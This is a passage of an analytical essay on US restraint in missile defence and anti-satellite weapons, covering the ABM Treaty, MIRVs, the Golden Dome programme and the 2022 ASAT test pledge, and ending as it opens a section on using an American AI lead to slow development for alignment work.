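McNamara recommended that Johnson seek an agreement with Moscow and build only a light defence in the meantime. In June 1967 Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey. Over lunch, McNamara explained to a "bemused" Kosygin why missile defences were destabilising, according to the National Security Archive (2021). McNamara later recalled Kosygin answering that defence was moral and offence was immoral. This answer suggests that Soviet leaders had not yet adopted the theory behind the later treaty.

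In a speech on 18 September 1967, McNamara argued against a heavy missile defence and announced a light one. The University of Toronto's *18 September 1967* summarises his warning of an "action-reaction phenomenon", in which the Soviet Union would build enough missiles to cancel out a heavy system. The light system, soon named Sentinel, was meant to protect the United States against China. A newspaper report, *U.S. To Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls*, put the light system's cost at $5 billion.

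The Chinese threat was a real reason to build a light defence. McNamara's memorandum estimated that 25 Chinese missiles could kill five million Americans without one and none with it. But he did not expect China to have a significant number of missiles before the mid-1970s, so the threat hardly explains the urgency. Halperin (2011), in *The Decision to Deploy the ABM*, looks for the explanation in bureaucratic and domestic politics. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted a larger system, and Congress, without being asked, had already voted nearly $168 million to prepare for production. McNamara expected most Americans to favour a defence simply because the Soviet Union was building one. Sentinel relieved some of this pressure, although TIME reported that critics attacked it both for doing too little and too much.

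Opposition to Sentinel grew once the Army chose sites, many of them near large cities. Residents of places such as Boston and Seattle objected to nuclear-armed interceptors in their suburbs. Hubert Humphrey, Johnson's former vice president, also turned against the project. In *Humphrey Opposes Deployment of Sentinel Anti-Ballistic Missile System* he argued that it would force another round of arms building and called for talks with Moscow.

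In March 1969 Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which used much the same equipment but would first protect missile silos in thinly populated states. The Senate split 50–50 that August on an amendment to stop it, and Vice President Spiro Agnew cast the deciding vote to save the programme. Over the next two years Congress paid for some work at the missile fields but refused to fund the sites that would have protected the population against China.

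### What the treaty limited

Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It allowed each country two missile defence sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. Each site could have up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors. NTI notes that the two sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not form the start of a regional defence. According to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, both countries also agreed not to develop, test or deploy defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles.

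The treaty's most detailed rules covered radars. It confined the radars around a capital to six complexes (treaty text, CVCE). Each country also had to put any new early-warning radars on its borders, facing outwards (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017). A radar there can warn of an attack but is badly placed to guide interceptors over the interior.

Negotiators worried about radars because these were the slowest part of a missile defence to build. Radars made up about two-thirds of the cost of McNamara's heavy system. A factory could turn out interceptors fairly quickly and a government could hide them, but a large phased-array radar took years to build and was the size of a big office block. A country that already had the radars for a nationwide defence could break out of the treaty by adding interceptors. The Department of State therefore read the treaty as banning even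 radars built for other purposes if they could provide the base for such a defence.

Satellites could photograph both launchers and radars, so the treaty needed no inspectors. The two governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide work from them, and set up a joint commission to handle complaints. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, each side had a high chance of detecting a violation without seeing anything that would help it in a war. It would also detect the violation years before the cheater had a working defence.

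The arrangement passed one hard test. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far from any border. The Soviet government claimed it was for tracking spacecraft, but in 1989 it admitted a violation and agreed to take the radar down. The United States had caught the cheating before it mattered, which it never did with Soviet biological weapons.

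In 1974 the two countries cut the allowance to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow, and the United States kept the one defending the missile field at Grand Forks, North Dakota. The American site became fully operational in October 1975, but Congress voted that autumn to close it, and the Army shut it down in early 1976. A hundred interceptors could not protect the silos from a large attack, especially once Soviet missiles carried several warheads each. The closure left the United States with less than the treaty allowed, while the Soviet Union kept and later modernised its defence of Moscow.

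### The race in multiple warheads

The United States had developed MIRVs partly as a hedge against Soviet missile defence. If the Soviet Union built thousands of interceptors, more warheads would overwhelm them. They were also a cheap way to hit more targets without buying more missiles. In 1966 McNamara already planned to put three warheads on each Minuteman III, a land-based missile, and to deploy more at sea on the new Poseidon. He projected that by mid-1976 the United States would have 6,931 warheads on about 1,680 missiles, and the Soviet Union no more than about 1,600 warheads, almost all of them one to a missile.

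MIRVs make it more tempting to strike first. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be reasonably sure of destroying one missile silo. With one warhead per missile, it uses up two missiles to destroy one and ends the attack worse off. With $m$ warheads per missile, each missile can destroy $m/2$ silos, so a missile with ten warheads can destroy five. Whichever side fires first therefore gains a large advantage against land-based missiles.

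The Defense Department understood this early. In one paper, McNamara calculated that if the Soviet Union put six warheads on each of 200 large missiles and made its smaller missiles more accurate, only 90 of about 1,000 American Minuteman missiles would survive a Soviet attack in 1974, compared with 710 in 1970. He responded by planning more American weapons, including MIRVs at sea. He does not seem to have considered in that paper whether limiting MIRVs would protect the Minuteman missiles better.

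The easiest time to agree on a limit on MIRVs was before the first tests. Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, but each side could track the other's test flights, and neither would rely on a MIRV it had never flown. Vannevar Bush and his colleagues had seen the same opportunity before the first hydrogen bomb test in 1952. The United States flew Minuteman III and Poseidon for the first time on 16 August 1968. Johnson was about to announce arms talks with Moscow, but he called off the announcement when the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia four days after the tests.

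In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 to ask Nixon to propose that the United States and the Soviet Union suspend deployment of new strategic weapons, including MIRVs. That month, American negotiators offered Moscow a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs, with inspectors at missile sites. The Soviet side proposed a ban on producing and deploying MIRVs, but not on testing them.

Each proposal favoured the side that made it. The United States had been testing for almost two years and the Soviet Union had not started, so a test ban would have hurt only the Soviet Union. The Soviet proposal would have let Soviet engineers catch up, and the United States could not have verified a production ban by satellite. Many American officials also expected Moscow to reject the inspectors that the American proposal required. The first Minuteman IIIs entered service in June 1970, before the negotiators had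 seriously explored a compromise.

The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in 1973 and deploying them around the end of 1974, so the American lead was between four and five years. That was longer than McNamara had feared. In 1966 he thought a Soviet programme begun at once could produce a working MIRV by 1971 or 1972. But Soviet missiles were larger than American ones and could carry more warheads, up to ten on the biggest, the SS-18. By the late 1970s American planners worried that a Soviet first strike could destroy most of the Minuteman force, much as McNamara had calculated.

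Henry Kissinger, who had managed the talks for Nixon, told reporters in December 1974 that he wished he had thought more carefully in 1969 and 1970 about what a world with MIRVs would be like. Officials had studied this question before he took office, but mostly treated Soviet MIRVs as a reason for more American weapons.

A ban might have failed anyway, because the Soviet military had good reason not to accept permanent inferiority. But the United States could have paused its own tests at little risk, because it already had more than 1,600 long-range missiles on land and at sea, and 64 interceptors around Moscow could not have stopped them. A pause in 1968 would also have addressed the Soviet complaint that a test ban froze the United States in the lead.

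### Mutual vulnerability or competition

A common explanation for the ABM Treaty is that both governments had come to accept mutual vulnerability, each leaving its own people exposed so that the other would not need more missiles or fear a first strike. According to a summary in Russian Life (2008), each country "leaves unchallenged the penetration capability" of the other's retaliatory missiles. The Soviet position also changed considerably after Glassboro. By 1971 Soviet negotiators wanted a treaty on missile defence alone, while the Americans insisted on limiting offensive missiles as well.

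Some historians think the United States was mainly trying to compete more cheaply. In *The Double Game* (2018), James Cameron argues that Nixon disliked leaving the country undefended but accepted the treaty because Congress would not pay for a serious defence. Maurer's *Competitive Arms Control* (2022) likewise treats the talks as a way to gain an advantage. The Soviet Union was adding missiles quickly, while Congress was unwilling to pay for more American ones. A five-year agreement signed alongside the treaty froze the number of launchers on each side. It left the Soviet Union with more missiles but did not limit MIRVs, bombers or accuracy, where the United States was ahead.

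The United States' next actions fit the competitive explanation better. The treaty removed the main public argument for MIRVs, since it limited the Soviet Union to 200 interceptors, too few to threaten American retaliation. If Nixon and Kissinger had fully accepted mutual vulnerability, they could have slowed the programme. Instead, they continued to deploy MIRVs, and the Defense Department worked to make them more accurate. Greater accuracy helps to destroy silos but is hardly necessary for destroying cities.

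But competition does not explain all the treaty's terms. If Nixon had only wanted to escape an unpopular programme, he could have accepted a limit for a few years, as he did with offensive missiles. Instead, he signed a treaty of unlimited duration that also banned testing defences in space and at sea, where American technology might have produced a much larger lead. Arms control officials who believed in stability influenced the details, even if the White House had other aims.

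Soviet leaders also wanted limits because they expected American missile defences to become better than their own. This made Safeguard more useful as a bargaining chip than it ever was as a defence. They could not be sure that Congress would keep refusing money, and the programme had survived by one vote in 1969, so Nixon was able to trade it for a freeze on Soviet launchers. The United States gave up deploying a weapon that it doubted would work, and its offensive missiles were an excellent alternative for deterring an attack.

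### The end of the treaty

President Reagan challenged the treaty in 1983 by announcing the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on space-based missile defence. Reason's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Estimated To Cost $1.2 Trillion, New Report Reveals* (2026) reports that the Clinton administration ended the programme after ten years and $30 billion. It never produced a system ready to deploy, so no president had to choose between deploying one and keeping the treaty.

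By the late 1990s American officials were more worried about smaller countries. North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan in 1998, and supporters of missile defence argued that such a country might use a few missiles to blackmail the United States. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the treaty. According to Dawn's *The ABM Treaty*, Article XV let either side withdraw with six months' notice if it considered its "supreme interests" in danger. Bush said the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and rogue states, and did not justify leaving by accusing Russia of cheating. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002.

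Russia's first reaction was restrained. President Putin called the decision a mistake, but in May 2002 he signed a new agreement with Bush to reduce deployed warheads. Russia's more important response came on 14 June, when it abandoned START II, a treaty the two countries had signed in 1993 to remove MIRVs from all land-based missiles. START II had never come into force, partly because the Russian parliament had made its approval depend on the survival of the ABM Treaty. Without limits on missile defence, Russia wanted to keep the option of putting many warheads on each missile.

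In 2018 Putin presented several new weapons, including a heavy missile and a glider that manoeuvres at very high speed, and said Russia had built them because the United States had left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. McNamara would have predicted this response, but the explanation was also convenient for Putin, whose generals may have wanted the weapons anyway.

The American defence was still small at the time. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* reports 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, fewer than half of what the treaty had permitted at a single site. The treaty would still have forbidden them, because they cover the whole country. The interceptors posed little threat to Russia's hundreds of missiles, so Russian planners were probably reacting more to what the United States might build later than to what it had.

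### Golden Dome

President Trump ordered a much larger defence in January 2025. The system, now called Golden Dome, was to stop missiles from major powers such as Russia and China as well as from smaller states, and the order called for interceptors in space. These would try to hit a missile in the first few minutes of flight, before it released its multiple warheads, so that one interceptor could destroy them all. The interceptors might also be able to attack satellites. No country has deployed such interceptors.

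Estimates of Golden Dome's cost differ by a factor of about twenty, mostly because they describe different systems. WMUK's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) reports Trump's original promise, and the Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) gives an independent estimate. Wilkins's *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (2026) reports the highest of the four figures below, which comes from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research organisation.

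| Source of estimate | Cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, May 2025 | $175 billion | A complete system by January 2029 |
| General Michael Guetlein, programme director, 2026 | $185 billion | The Pentagon's own design, to 2035 |
| Congressional Budget Office, May 2026 | $1.2 trillion | A system broadly matching Trump's order, for 20 years |
| American Enterprise Institute | $3.6 trillion | A more ambitious system, for 20 years |

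Space-based interceptors account for most of the difference. A satellite in low orbit spends most of its time out of reach of any given launch site, so the defender needs a great many to keep a few in range. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* reports that the budget office's estimate includes 7,800 satellites at $22 million each, with nearly 1,600 replacements a year because each lasts only five years. The total is about $720 billion. The interceptors could engage only ten targets at once, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*.

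The satellites would cost $72 billion for each missile they could engage in a single salvo. If the cost grows in proportion to the number of targets, a rival that could launch ten more missiles at once would force the United States to double the constellation. At the ratio least favourable to defence in McNamara's table, an attacker could offset four dollars of defence by spending one. For the ratio to be no worse today, each additional missile would have to cost the rival at least $18 billion, far more than any intercontinental missile costs. The ratio is therefore much worse for the defender than it was in 1966, at least for this layer of the system.

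Guetlein replies that the budget office "is not estimating what I'm building". In September 2026 he gave the first public details of his plan, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first stage, due by 2028, would connect existing equipment to guard against a limited attack by a smaller state or a surprise strike on American leaders. The second, due by 2035, would add newer technology. MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years* quotes him as saying that space-based interceptors will not go into production if they prove unaffordable. The Pentagon has thus moved partway back towards Sentinel's purpose, a thin defence against weaker opponents, although Trump's order still names strong opponents.

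By the end of November 2026 the programme had money for its early work but not for most of the later work. Congress provided about $24 billion in 2025. The Pentagon asked for another $17.1 billion through a special budget bill that now looks unlikely to pass. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that Senate appropriators instead offered $9.4 billion in extra regular funding and demanded an independent cost estimate. The programme's deputy director said work was continuing under existing contracts, but Guetlein had warned in August that the dispute put the whole programme at risk.

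Twelve companies have been competing to develop the space-based interceptors, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. On 30 November, CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports* said officials had dropped five firms from parts of the contest after the first round of tests. The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО* adds that Democrats, who have questioned the programme's cost and whether it is needed, will take control of Congress in January 2027. Waterman's *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency* (2026) quotes a former defence official who doubts that the programme will survive a change of president. Congress may again restrain American missile defence by refusing to pay for it, as it did with Safeguard, but this time the United States would get nothing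 from a rival in return.

Russia and China said in May 2025 that Golden Dome could provoke a global arms race, and in May 2026 they objected that it upset the balance between offensive and defensive weapons, according to Soha's *Vì sao Nga*. Critics in the United States also consider it a threat to stability, including Lamb and Grego (2026) in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*. It is too early to tell how much Russia and China will build in response. China was already digging hundreds of new missile silos in 2021, four years before Trump's order, so Golden Dome cannot have started that expansion. Chinese planners may have been preparing for a larger American defence before the United States decided to build one, just as McNamara prepared for thousands of Soviet interceptors that never appeared.

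## Restraint on anti-satellite weapons, 1959–2026

An interceptor that can hit a warhead above the atmosphere can usually hit a satellite too, so the history of anti-satellite weapons (ASATs) overlaps with that of missile defence. The United States tested its first ASAT in 1959, kept a nuclear one ready from 1964 to 1975, and cancelled a non-nuclear one in 1988. In 2022 it promised to stop destroying satellites in missile tests. Presidents chose some of this restraint, but much of the rest came from Congress, cost and technical problems.

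### Ways to attack a satellite

The crudest anti-satellite weapon is a nuclear explosion in space. It destroys nearby satellites with X-rays and leaves radiation in the Earth's magnetic field that harms other satellites for months or years, whoever owns them. A direct-ascent weapon is a missile launched from the ground, a ship or an aircraft that reaches its target without going into orbit. It needs no explosive, because a kilogram of metal striking at 10 kilometres a second releases about 50 megajoules, as much as 12 kilograms of TNT.

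A co-orbital weapon is a satellite that manoeuvres close to its target and then rams, shoots or grabs it. These weapons are hard to define. The Los Angeles Times' *There's a lack of transparency in what space weapons nations are pursuing* (2026) recounts how a Chinese satellite towed a dead one out of its orbit in 2022. The same technique could remove someone else's working satellite. Jamming drowns out a satellite's radio signals, and its effect usually ends when the jammer stops. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) also covers lasers, microwaves and cyberattacks. It finds that states are using only non-destructive methods in current wars.

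The United States depends on space more than any other country and has by far the most satellites, according to RNT Foundation's *ASATs, debris, EW… Global Counter-space Report* (2026). Suppose satellites are worth 100 points to one state's forces and 20 to its rival's. The first state's threat to reply in kind is a weak deterrent, because the rival might accept a loss of 20 to inflict a loss of 100. The first state would be better off if neither side had anti-satellite weapons, even if its own were the best. This changes if the rival starts to depend on satellites as well, or uses them to find and attack the first state's forces.

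### The nuclear weapons, 1959–1975

In October 1959 an American bomber launched a missile called Bold Orion, which passed within about four miles of Explorer 6, an American research satellite. Only a nuclear warhead could have destroyed the satellite from that distance.

The United States soon learned that such a warhead would also damage satellites it was not aimed at. On 9 July 1962, in a test called Starfish Prime, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton device 400 kilometres above Johnston Island in the Pacific. Electrons from the explosion collected in the Earth's magnetic field and damaged the solar cells and electronics of satellites that passed through them. At least seven satellites, roughly a third of those in low orbit, failed over the following months. They included Britain's first satellite, Ariel 1, and Telstar, an American communications satellite launched the day after the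 explosion.

President Kennedy's administration nevertheless ordered two nuclear ASATs, because it feared that the Soviet Union would put bombs in orbit. It was willing to lose some satellites to stop an orbiting bomb. The Army used its Nike-Zeus missile as an ASAT from 1963 to 1966, and the Air Force kept Thor missiles ready on Johnston Island from 1964. The Thor's warhead could destroy a satellite about five miles away. But the missiles could reach only satellites that passed near the island, and the 1963 test ban ruled out a test with a live warhead.

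The orbiting bombs were never deployed, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned them. In 1970, to save money, the Pentagon allowed a month to get the Thors ready, and in 1972 a hurricane damaged the site. The Air Force closed the system in 1975. This was hardly restraint, because the weapon was expensive, no longer had a target, and would have wrecked American satellites if used.

### Why Washington did not copy the Soviet interceptor

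The Soviet Union built a co-orbital weapon, an interceptor that entered orbit, approached its target within one or two orbits, and exploded into fragments. Soviet engineers first destroyed a target with it in 1968 and tested it about 20 times by 1982, with a break between 1971 and 1976. It could be launched only when the target's path crossed the launch site, and it could not reach the American early-warning satellites, which orbited tens of thousands of kilometres higher.

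The United States did not respond with a similar weapon for years. Paul Stares, whose *The Militarization of Space* (1985) is the standard account of American policy in this period, attributes this largely to the imbalance in what each side could lose. The United States relied on a few long-lived reconnaissance satellites, while the Soviet Union launched dozens of short-lived ones every year and could soon replace any it lost. American officials also did not want to encourage attacks on spy satellites, which Moscow had come to tolerate and which the ABM Treaty protected from 1972. This is the clearest case of presidential restraint in the early record, although the United States gave up little because a matching weapon would have been of limited use.

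By 1976 the Soviet navy was using satellites to locate American ships so that it could aim missiles at them, and in February of that year the Soviet Union resumed its interceptor tests. Scientists who studied the problem for President Ford concluded that an American ASAT would do little to deter attacks on American satellites, but that it could protect the fleet by destroying the Soviet satellites tracking it. On 18 January 1977, two days before he left office, Ford ordered the Pentagon to develop a non-nuclear ASAT.

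### Carter's talks and Andropov's moratorium

President Carter continued Ford's programme while he tried to negotiate a limit that would make it unnecessary. American and Soviet delegations met in Helsinki in June 1978, in Bern early in 1979 and in Vienna that spring. The Soviet Union did not test its interceptor in this period.

The delegations disagreed about what counted as a weapon. Soviet negotiators wanted to include the American Space Shuttle because it could retrieve satellites from orbit, and they would not promise to leave other countries' satellites alone. American officials were also divided, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of attacking the satellites that tracked American ships. A ban on tests would have been easy to verify but would have left the Soviet Union with the only working non-nuclear ASAT. Banning possession would have been fairer but much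 harder to verify, because a government could hide interceptors in a warehouse and launch them on ordinary rockets. The talks had not resolved this when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and Carter did not resume them. Soviet tests began again in April 1980.

In August 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, told visiting American senators that his country would not be the first to put ASATs in space as long as others also refrained. The Soviet Union had already tested its weapon many times, and the United States had not yet flown its own. The offer would therefore have preserved a Soviet lead, just as the American proposal in 1970 to ban tests of multiple warheads would have preserved an American one. President Reagan went ahead with testing. In 1984 his administration told Congress that it had found no ASAT agreement that was both verifiable and in American interests.

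### Congress and the F-15 missile

The new American weapon was a missile that an F-15 fighter launched during a steep climb. It released a small vehicle that found the satellite by its heat and hit it. An F-15 could fly beneath the target's path, so the system was faster and more flexible than the Soviet one. On 13 September 1985 it destroyed Solwind, an American research satellite that was still returning data, about 550 kilometres up. The collision left 285 trackable pieces of debris, and the last of them took almost twenty years to fall out of orbit.

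Congress had been attaching conditions to the tests since 1983, and after Solwind it used the defence budget to stop them. Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* notes that Congress barred tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union did not test, and that Reagan threatened in 1986 to veto a bill that kept the ban. This was reciprocal restraint without a treaty, and it needed no inspectors because American radars could detect whether the Soviet Union had launched an interceptor at a target. The Soviet Union did not resume its tests, but it kept its existing interceptors.

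The Air Force could still test the missile by aiming it at stars, and did so twice in 1986. Those launches showed that the sensor could find a faint source of heat, but not that the vehicle could again hit a target. The programme's estimated cost rose from about $500 million to more than $5 billion, and the Pentagon cancelled it in 1988. Congress had not ordered the cancellation, and the missile also had technical problems. But the ban had delayed the programme, and its cost was hard to defend when the missile could not be tested properly.

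| When the United States held back | Main reasons |
|---|---|
| No copy of the Soviet interceptor, 1968–1976 | Choice by successive presidents, who valued American satellites more than a chance to attack Soviet ones |
| End of the Thor system, 1975 | Cost, storm damage and the lack of a target |
| No tests against objects in space, from the end of 1985 | Congress, over Reagan's objections |
| End of the F-15 missile, 1988 | Cost and technical delay, which the congressional ban made worse |

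Historians emphasise different reasons for this restraint. In *The Politics of Space Security* (2008), James Clay Moltz stresses environmental learning. He argues that Starfish Prime showed both superpowers that some weapons would make space unusable for everyone, which gave each a selfish reason to avoid them. This explains the end of nuclear tests in space very well, but it explains less about 1985, when the Pentagon blew up a satellite and accepted the debris.

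Aaron Bateman's *Weapons in Space* (2024) links the failure of ASAT limits in the 1980s to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. Missile defence and ASATs used much of the same technology, so an administration that wanted missile defence could not easily ban ASATs. A test in September 1986 strongly supports his argument. While Congress was forbidding ASAT tests against objects in space, the Strategic Defense Initiative launched two spacecraft on one rocket and made them collide in orbit. The ban did not stop the test because it counted as missile defence research. Stares's account better fits the years before Ford, when American officials saw little to gain from an ASAT of their own.

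### Four satellites destroyed, 2007–2021

After Solwind, no state destroyed a satellite with a missile for more than 21 years. Four states have since done so once each, always against their own satellites.

| Test | Height | Trackable debris |
|---|---|---|
| China, January 2007 | About 865 km | More than 3,500 pieces |
| United States, February 2008 | About 240 km | About 175 pieces |
| India, March 2019 | About 280 km | About 60 pieces in an early NASA count |
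| Russia, November 2021 | About 500 km | More than 1,800 pieces |

The Chinese and American debris counts come from Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits*, and the Russian one from Secure World Foundation's *Focus Issue*. The altitude of a collision matters more than the number of pieces it creates, because the thinner air higher up takes much longer to drag debris down. Most of the American debris burned up within 48 hours, according to Asia Times' *US aims to ban anti-satellite missile tests* (2022). More than 2,500 pieces from the Chinese test were still in orbit 18 years later. The Secure World Foundation report counts 2,773 pieces remaining from all ASAT tests by these four countries, about nine-tenths of them from China's test.

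The American government said it shot down its satellite in 2008 to keep a tank of toxic fuel from falling on people. Many foreign observers suspected it was a reply to China's anti-satellite test 13 months earlier. The Navy used a modestly modified SM-3, a missile defence interceptor already carried on its ships. The United States thus showed that it could destroy a satellite in low orbit without a dedicated anti-satellite programme.

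India tested an anti-satellite weapon in 2019 partly because it wanted to do so before any ban was agreed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested a nuclear device before 1967, which excludes India, and Indian strategists did not want a future ban on anti-satellite weapons to exclude it in the same way. A proposed limit on testing can therefore prompt a state that is behind to test, if it expects the limit to become permanent.

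Russia's test in 2021 did more to change American policy. The debris forced the seven people on the International Space Station, two of them Russian, to shelter in their capsules. The station had to manoeuvre around a piece of the debris in June 2022.

### The pledge of April 2022

Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 18 April 2022 that the United States would no longer conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent ASAT missiles, calling such tests "dangerous." The United States was the first country to make this commitment (Carnegie Endowment, 2022). The pledge was unilateral and changed little in practice. SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022) describes it as confirming what had been implicit American policy since 2008.

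Each word of the pledge narrows it.

| What the United States might do | Does the pledge rule it out? |
|---|---|
| Destroy a satellite in a test with a missile from the ground, a ship or an aircraft | Yes |
| Fire the same missile past a satellite, or at an empty point in space | No |
| Develop, build and deploy such missiles | No |
| Destroy an enemy satellite with one in a war | No |
| Test a weapon that is already in orbit, even if it destroys its target | No |
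| Jam, dazzle or hack a satellite | No |
| Test missile defence interceptors against missiles | No |

Canada joined the pledge against destructive anti-satellite tests in May 2022, New Zealand in July, Japan and Germany in September, and Britain and South Korea in October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). Australia, France and Switzerland followed before the end of the year. *3 more countries pledge not to conduct destructive anti-satellite tests* (2023) adds the Netherlands, Austria and Italy. By January 2025, 38 countries had made the pledge, including the United States. None of the other 37 has destroyed a satellite, so most of them gave up tests they were unlikely to conduct.

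In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states to make the same commitment (SpaceNews, 2023). China and Russia voted against the resolution, and India abstained. All three had already tested, so a ban would not have kept them from acquiring the capability. They objected mainly that the resolution left out the weapons they worried about most. China and Russia want a treaty against placing weapons in orbit, which would stop American space-based interceptors but do little to limit ground-based missiles. The United States replies that such a treaty would be unverifiable and would not clearly define a weapon.

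The Lowy Institute article fairly concludes that each side offers a binding rule only where it gives up little that it values. But countries can verify the American rule without inspecting satellites or guessing their purpose, which would be an advantage no matter who proposed it. A destructive test leaves debris in orbit that any country with good radars can detect.

### What the pledge cost

The United States gave up very little. The Federation of American Scientists article explains why its missile defence interceptors are a good substitute for a dedicated anti-satellite weapon. They use the same rockets, guidance and homing vehicles as such a weapon would, and a satellite is an easier target than a warhead. The satellite follows a path that anyone can calculate in advance, it carries no decoys, and the attacker can choose when to fire.

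Reach is not a serious obstacle either. If a missile leaves the ground at speed $v$ and gravity is $g$, its greatest range $R$ and its greatest height $h$ are roughly

$$R = \frac{v^2}{g}, \qquad h = \frac{v^2}{2g} = \frac{R}{2}$$

A missile with a range of 2,000 kilometres can therefore lift the same payload to about 1,000 kilometres, high enough to reach most satellites in low orbit. The formula ignores air resistance and the curve of the Earth, but the article uses the same rule of thumb.

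The Federation of American Scientists argues that Washington would almost certainly not have made the pledge if it had doubted its ability to disrupt enemy satellites. The Lowy Institute article imagines a Pentagon planner who finds it hard to trust a weapon that nobody can test destructively. This objection has some force, because the American shot of 2008 hit a satellite at 240 kilometres, and most of the satellites that the Pentagon would want to attack are at least twice as high. The Pentagon's confidence that it could hit them has to come from the 1985 test, which used a different weapon, and from interceptor tests against missiles.

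Direct-ascent missiles are also becoming less useful as satellite constellations grow. In *New Anti-Satellite Weapons Now Officially A Top U.S. Priority* (Trevithick, 2026), the deputy commander of US Space Command invites America's adversaries to try to shoot down 10,000 satellites with such missiles. He expects cyberattacks and lasers to be the real danger to large constellations, because they can affect many satellites at once or be repeated at little cost. The same reasoning applies to American attacks on Chinese constellations. China had fewer than 100 satellites in 2013 and now has about 1,900, of which more than 500 observe the Earth and help it track American ships and aircraft.

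Debris hurts the country with the most satellites more than anyone else. The Defense Department strongly supported the pledge for this reason, and its leaders had already told their commanders in 2021 to limit long-lived debris. With the pledge, the United States restrained its testing after it had proved its weapon. It kept a substitute and stood to gain the most if other states followed.

It is too early to tell whether other countries have followed. None is publicly known to have destroyed a satellite with a missile since the pledge. But China, India and Russia carried out only three such tests between them in the fifteen years before it. If tests had continued at random at that rate, the chance of none between April 2022 and December 2026 would still have been about 40 per cent.

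### Its status in December 2026

The United States has not publicly withdrawn the pledge, but the present administration has not confirmed that it still applies. In August 2026 Trevithick called it "unclear" whether the moratorium was in force. In October the Lowy Institute article treated it as a standing policy that any administration could drop, since Congress has never made it law. Two congressional resolutions backing the UN vote were introduced in 2022 and lapsed soon afterward.

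American diplomats have stopped promoting the pledge. The United States' *Thematic Discussion on Outer Space* (2025), a statement to a UN committee, calls for non-binding measures that do not limit "freedom to operate in outer space", but it does not mention the pledge. None of the seven proposals that the United States put to a UN working group in July 2026 mentioned it either. These omissions are odd because the pledge is non-binding, as the United States says it prefers. *Space security governance* (Raju, 2026) reports that in 2025 the United States and Israel were the only states to vote against the General Assembly's annual resolution on preventing an arms race in space. The administration may have lost interest in this kind of diplomacy.

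The US military is also asking for new weapons. In August 2026 General Stephen Whiting, head of Space Command, listed among his highest priorities the ability to attack satellites, both by physical impact and by other means. On 14 September Troy Meink, secretary of the Air Force, said that the United States already had weapons in orbit. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026) describes this as the first such admission. Meink did not say what the weapons were and told reporters that details would weaken their deterrent effect, according to Hindustan Times' *US says it has weapons in orbit*. The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit but not conventional ones, and the 2022 pledge does not cover either.

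The case for these weapons resembles the one that persuaded Ford. American officials say that Chinese satellites now guide weapons against American forces, so attacking those satellites would have a benefit it lacked in the 1960s. China also depends on its satellites much more than the Soviet Union did, so threatening them should be a better deterrent. Some Americans think their country has waited too long. Charles Galbreath, a retired Space Force colonel, believes that China and, to a lesser extent, Russia are ahead in ASATs (Washington Times, 2026). If he is right, the 2022 pledge is probably not the cause, because it left the United States free to develop any ASAT.

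In late October 2026, China tested a weapon in low orbit. *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say* (2026) cites four unnamed people who knew of the test. One said the weapon was part of a system for attacking satellites with a missile or projectile, and two said the test left no debris field that endangered other spacecraft. Business Standard's *Pentagon confirms China tested space-based weapon system in October* reports that the Pentagon confirmed the test on 1 December and that President Trump responded that "we test weapons in space" too. The test would not have broken the American pledge even if China had made it.

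Russia may be preparing to put a nuclear weapon in orbit. CBS News' *Pentagon confirms China tested a space weapon* relays German press reports that NATO intelligence services expect such a launch. NATO has not confirmed this, and in 2024 Russia denied American claims that it was developing such a weapon. Detonating one in orbit would repeat Starfish Prime, but among thousands of satellites instead of a few dozen. Russia has fewer satellites to lose than the United States or China, so it might be less deterred by the kind of damage that led both superpowers to stop nuclear tests in space.

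## Proposals to spend an AI lead on safety, and how long it would last

Most proposals to spend an American lead in AI would use it when AI systems become able to do AI research themselves. Each new model could then help build the next, so capabilities might grow much faster. Work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, might not keep up. Slowing down at that point would give alignment researchers more time, and they would have more capable models to study and to help them.

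### Where a delay would do the most good

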